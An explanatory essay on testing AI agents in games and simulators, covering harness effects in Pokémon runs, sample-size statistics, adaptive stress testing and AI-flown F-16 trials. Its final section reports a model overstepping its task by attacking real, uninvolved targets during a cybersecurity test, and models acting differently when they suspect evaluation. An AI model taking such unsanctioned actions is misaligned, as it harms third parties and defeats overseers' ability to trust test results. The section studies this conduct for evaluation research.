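*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby et al., 2026) tries to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Agents played Pokémon Emerald until they beat the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones on the way. The game kept running while they thought. The paper describes each harness by what it shows of the game, which tools it offers, how it stores memories, how it gives feedback and whether it uses extra training.

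Without a harness, leading models completed essentially none of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. General-purpose coding harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, did not solve the problem, even with a path-finding tool. Their agents made false assumptions about their progress in the game. Five leading models could finish the route with the organisers' own harness, which adds separate helpers for battles, puzzles, checking objectives and reviewing past actions.

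| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz (competition winner) | 40 minutes |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Anthonys | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Deepest | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, organisers' harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

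In 2025, 22 teams entered a competition on this route, and six finished. The two fastest, Heatz and Hamburg PokéRunners, used reinforcement learning. Heatz had a language model write a script for each part of the route, trained neural networks to imitate the scripts, and then improved the networks through play. The networks found shorter routes and skipped unnecessary battles. Two other teams, Anthonys and Deepest, put a language model in a harness.

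The ranking depends on whether the organisers count time or actions. Deepest needed only 649 actions, compared with 1,608 for Heatz, but it took much longer to choose each one and finished fifth by time.

When two models use the same harness, the harness can't be the whole reason for a gap in their performance, though it may suit one model better than the other. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the model fixed and let three automatic methods rewrite the instructions, memory or code around it after each game. In a combat game, the method that rewrote the harness raised the average score on new levels from 0.674 to 1.427.

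That is a large gain from the same model, but gains were uneven. The three methods, each applied to six games, improved scores on new levels of the same difficulty in 16 of 18 cases. On levels the agents had already played, scores fell in 8 of 18. On a set of harder Minecraft-style tasks, one revised harness lowered the score from 1.000 to 0.600. A failure that disappears with a new harness may therefore return in a slightly different task. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 also depended on how the harness handled its memory, which is another reason to name the harness beside every score.

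### Pokémon from 2025 to late 2026

The public Pokémon runs are hard to compare for the same reason. Anthropic's David Hershey started streaming Claude's attempts in February 2025. According to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*, independent developers then set up the GPT and Gemini streams, and the companies later gave them some support. Each developer built a different harness. In mid-2025, they differed as follows:

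| | Information besides the screen image | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Location, walkable squares, team statistics | Path-finder, knowledge base | Summaries in files |
| GPT | Location, team statistics, money, tile colours | Buttons, a small map it built itself | Goal tracker and notepad |
| Gemini | Positions of objects, which squares it could enter | Path-finder, code, tools it wrote itself | Notepad and marked maps |

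Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* recounts that in spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes spent days in Viridian Forest, an early maze. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that year in about 406 hours, and GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps. Karten and colleagues point out that the projects define a step differently, so nobody can convert one result into the other. All three streams also paused the game between actions, so slow thinking did not hurt the agents in the game.

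By early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had finished Pokémon Crystal, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had also finished later games in the series. Claude Opus 4.5 had not finished Pokémon Red as of January, but its harness gave it different help, so this doesn't show that it is the weakest model.

The decision model Jev finished Red on 23 September 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it crossed one ladder 124 times in ten minutes. When Jev got into a loop, the harness was changed to ask for a decision every six seconds instead of about once a second. A month later, the *SpeedrunBench* runs tested Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 on the same harness, but only as far as the first badge. All three reached it, and Opus 5 was the fastest. The question for the best models is now how quickly they finish and how much help they need.

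### How many runs are enough?

A single completed game proves that an agent can win but says little about how often it will. If an agent succeeds with probability q, the chance that it succeeds in all of n independent runs is qⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest success rate that a perfect record leaves plausible:

q = 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% limit. An agent with a lower success rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

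| Runs, all successful | Success rate could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

The last row also means that after 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. This follows from reversing the rule of 3 ÷ p test episodes, since 3 ÷ 1,000 is 0.3%.

Tom's Hardware reported that GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, a result that belongs in the top row if nothing is known about other attempts. Successes also attract more attention than failures. An agent that wins 5% of its games will more likely than not win at least once in 14 attempts, and a headline about that win would look the same as one about a reliable agent. A win rate at a stated difficulty is more informative. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models now win over 90% of games of that card-based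 dungeon crawler at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest.

Small samples can reveal a large change. In Andrzejewski's diamond task, successes rose from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5. If his changes had made no difference, a split this favourable to the agent would occur by chance only once in 252 cases. However, the true success rate after the changes could be as low as 55%.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If an agent always picks its most probable action and the simulator uses the same random seed, repeating an episode 1,000 times gives the same result each time, and so provides no more evidence about the agent than running it once. Learning more requires new seeds, maps or starting positions.

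To measure how much their scores varied, Ouyang and colleagues ran all 170 tasks ten times with two Qwen models, each using two kinds of controls. The completion rate had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were only 0.6 points apart, or one task out of 170, so their ranking is little evidence that one is better than the other.

Rerunning an agent on the same tasks does not show how much its score depends on which tasks were chosen. If an agent completes 20% of 170 tasks, its score would typically shift by about √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 170), or 3 percentage points, on a different set of 170 similar tasks. One agent could therefore lead another by two points in every rerun but not on new tasks.

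## Do failures in simulation predict failures outside it?

More test runs give a more precise failure rate for the simulator, but they don't show how the agent would perform elsewhere. A simulator can mislead testers by producing failures that would never happen where people want to use the agent, and by hiding failures that would.

These two errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent would fail in 10 of 100 real situations, and fails in 12 of the same 100 situations when they are simulated, with 8 failures in common. The simulated rate of 12% is close to the true 10%, but a third of the simulated failures are artefacts of the simulator, and the tester misses a fifth of the real ones. The tester therefore has to check whether the same situations cause failures in both places. Skills can carry over even without that check. For example, training in GTAGym's rebuilt city raised a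 model's success in the original game.

### Stuck between a cart and a rock

*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes Buddy, an agent that Riot Games built to look for faults in games. Buddy plays Dogwood, an unpublished role-playing game, so its language model cannot have read a walkthrough. The agent mostly reads the state of the game as text and gives commands such as "go to this place", which the game carries out.

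Characters in Dogwood find their way with a navigation mesh, a hidden map of the surfaces they can walk on. If the mesh has a gap or conflicts with an object in the scene, a character can get stuck, and many of Buddy's difficulties began this way. In one run, Buddy got stuck between a cart and a large rock, tried several ways out, freed itself and went on with its quest.

Maniar and Banatt attribute those wasted steps to a bug in the game, because the game's own characters can get stuck in the same place. A benchmark might instead count them as poor navigation by the agent. A person steering with a keyboard might never notice the bug, since people don't need the mesh to find a route.

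The researchers also built a test with 48 groups of quests, each with two versions, one with a planted bug and one without. Agents played all 96 versions without being able to see the game's code and reported anything that didn't work as they expected. A separate judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, then compared each report with the code, the list of planted bugs and the full record of the agent's actions. It classified each report as a planted bug, a real bug that nobody had planted, a false report or undecided. It excluded problems caused only by the agent's tools.

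| Agent | Reports | Planted bugs found (of 48) | Other bugs found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 21 | 3 | 8.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74 | 26 | 10 | 2.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 31 | 11 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56 | 31 | 10 | 10.7% |

Most reports were correct, but even the best agents missed 17 planted bugs. The figures also depend on the judge, which did not replay the game and assessed reports from another copy of itself.

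A learning agent can exploit a fault in its simulator, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they surfed on boxes. A robot on a real floor could not do this, so the trick does not predict how a robot would behave with real boxes. It does suggest that the same training method would exploit other faults that raise the reward, which is a good reason to fix them before training.

### What simulators leave out

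Maniar and Banatt's main runs also show how a simulator can hide a failure. To save time, the researchers made the character invincible and let it win every fight instantly, so these runs could not show whether an agent would retreat in time or die. In a separate run with normal combat, GPT-6 Astra fled from a group of bandits when it had 5 of its 110 health points left. It then bought a helmet and some poison, hired two allies and won the second fight.

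Simulators often leave out damage, as well as sensor noise, delay and realistic human reactions.

Sensor noise matters most when a small error changes a decision. The simulated car in several of the stress-testing experiments ignores pedestrians until they are in the street. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, an error of a few centimetres in the measured position could determine whether the car brakes. This would never happen in a simulator that gives the car exact positions.

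A simulation that leaves out delay can hide many failures. In GTAGym, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by more than a third when the game kept running while the model computed its next action.

Human reactions are harder to add. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, consider a tester who has a pedestrian cross the road in a straight line and varies only the walking speed. Thousands of these tests would be easy to run, but none would include a pedestrian who wanders into a sensor's blind spot or whose path provokes a dangerous manoeuvre. Testing every path is impossible, because even three choices at each of 50 steps give 3⁵⁰ paths, or about 7 × 10²³.

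Koren and Kochenderfer used a search to choose the simulated pedestrian's movements, and trained it on a range of starting positions and speeds so that one search could cover them all. But if real pedestrians often do something that their model treats as very rare, the search will tend to avoid it.

### Repeating a crude failure in a detailed simulator

A more detailed simulator leaves out less, but it usually runs more slowly. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, reduce the cost by finding a failure in a crude simulator and then looking for a similar one in a detailed simulator. Their method has four steps:

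1. Adaptive stress testing finds a sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail in the crude simulator.
2. The method replays this sequence in the detailed simulator and starts a new search ten steps before the end.
3. Each time the search finds a failure, its starting point moves back four steps, until it reaches the beginning.
4. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a failure, the method rejects the original failure as an artefact of the crude simulator.

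The new search can change the disturbances as it runs, so the two failures may differ. Starting near the end makes the task easier because the search has to learn only the last few steps at first.

The researchers tested the method on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, and compared it with a search that used only the detailed simulator.

| What the crude simulator simplified | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, new method | Share of direct search | Crude steps |
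|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1) | 44,800 | 19,760 | 44.1% | 25,600 |
| Positions and speeds (rounded) | 46,800 | 13,320 | 28.5% | 57,200 |
| Sensor readings (no smoothing of noise) | 44,800 | 18,600 | 41.5% | 112,000 |
| Perception (no detailed laser-sensor model) | 135,000 | 6,330 | 4.7% | 100,000 |

These savings apply only to detailed steps. In the third row, the method used 130,600 steps in total, nearly three times as many as the direct search. It saves computing time there only if a crude step takes less than about 23% as long as a detailed one.

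Commercial simulators are likely to be slow. In Nvidia's DriveSim, the method took ten hours and 4,060 detailed steps to find a failure. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours.

Reusing the neural network from the crude search reduced the number of detailed steps further, in two cases to 6.1% of the number a direct search needed. In other attempts, the reused network found no failure but a new network did, so a tester who relied on the reused network could have dismissed a real failure as an artefact.

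In all five published cases, a failure in the crude simulator led to one in the detailed simulator, so the results don't show how well the method rejects artefacts. Koren and colleagues also warn that the method may miss failures that have no close equivalent in the crude simulator, which makes it a poor way to estimate total risk. A failure that appears in both simulators may depend on an assumption they share, and only a test outside them can show whether it does.

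### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

Fighter aircraft have provided such a test. The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that software can fly. After the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA continued its work on AI pilots, and agents from four developers flew the aircraft with a safety pilot on board, according to DARPA (2023).

The dogfighting agents had learned from billions of simulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that these simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. An agent could therefore have won a simulated fight with a turn that would break a real aircraft. The team added structural limits before the live flights.

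The aircraft also has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. The team started with defensive manoeuvres before it let the agents fly head-on at another aircraft. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

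In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other. In simulation, Heron's agent had sometimes come within 100 feet of a collision.

Little is public about what went wrong. The programme's manager said that pilots never had to take control from the AI during the flights leading up to the dogfights. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) cites a DARPA video according to which the aircraft never violated human pilots' norms for safe flight. Officials would not say how many dogfights the AI won.

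DARPA's statement on the first flights, reprinted by I-Connect007 as *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, acknowledges some differences from the simulations. Shield AI, one of the developers, gives a more specific example in *Autonomy for the World*. Its agent was too aggressive in flight when it closed in for a gunshot, so the company retrained it. Heron's head-on attacks might have led people to expect this kind of problem, but one example is not enough to show that simulations predict such faults reliably.

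The safe flights are good evidence that the whole system worked, including the structural limits, the safety trips and the pilot. They are weaker evidence about the agents alone, because the added limits may have prevented failures the agents would otherwise have had. Outsiders would need lists of the failures in simulation and in flight to work out how well one predicted the other.

Researchers have also tested a safety filter, which changes a pilot's commands only when they would break a limit. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a filter with a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulation of the X-62A that was based on flight data and included time delays. The filter kept the simulated aircraft within its limits.

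In September 2024, another filter flew on the real aircraft. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), it passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. Even if these were 14 independent repetitions of the same test, the true success rate could be as low as 81%. A human was flying, so the result also doesn't show how the filter would work with an AI agent at the controls.

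Newer flights have begun to include conditions that earlier ones left out. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to intercept a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights and mentions no failed attempts. By July 2026, an agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, according to DARPA (2026).

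Varying the simulator can also prepare agents for the difference between simulation and flight. An agent that learns under many conditions is less likely to depend on one that is inaccurate. Aerospace America describes a 2025 project, Have Remy, which trained agents to avoid missiles in simplified, randomised simulations and then tried them on the X-62A.

### When a model thinks the target isn't real

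A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it believes the people in a scenario are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test will exaggerate the danger. It may also behave better than usual because it thinks somebody is checking its conduct, in which case the test will hide the danger. The word "game" alone may change a model's behaviour, as it seemed to when one added sentence made GPT-4o attack less often in the energy-gathering world.

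A model can also mistake real people for simulated ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

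Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident from just before it began (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). This time, a simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing the model did could reach a real person. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved. They tested nine amounts, from none to all 16, with 25 replays of each.

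The extra information did not reduce the attacks. Mythos 5 continued in 25 of 25 replays even with all 16 additions. When the researchers asked it separately about the same situation, it needed only about four additions to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

If a sincere mistake about the maintainer had been the main cause, the evidence should have made more of a difference. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning" as an explanation, in which the model reaches conclusions that let it finish its task. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, even though the year really was 2026.

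This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the researchers had little information about how the model was trained and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its action. The replays were also simulations, so a model that called the maintainer simulated was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it recognised simulations too often.

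When Anthropic replayed the incident from the same point with Mythos 5 and three other models, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for the others, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, running each scenario two to five times. In each one, they gave the model a security task with a permitted target and recorded whether it tried to attack somebody else. The table also shows how often the models wrote in their reasoning that the results they received were fabricated.

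| Model | Attempted an attack outside the task | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because Astra might be more careful if it thought the targets were real. Its attacks still broke the rules of its task.

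The low rates for the newer Claude models have the opposite problem. These models suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, but Mythos 5 raised this in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising this kind of test. The scenarios didn't randomise awareness of being tested, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

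The simulated scenarios reproduced the kind of failure that had happened outside a simulation, and Mythos 5 failed most often. However, the rates are not directly comparable. The original figure, 9 of 43 runs (21%), covered a wider range of unsanctioned actions, and the new scenarios began after several failed attempts at the task, when a model may be more likely to look for another way to complete it.

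Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation, because models sometimes say this during real work. They cite OpenAI, which found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that the model believed it was in a simulation.
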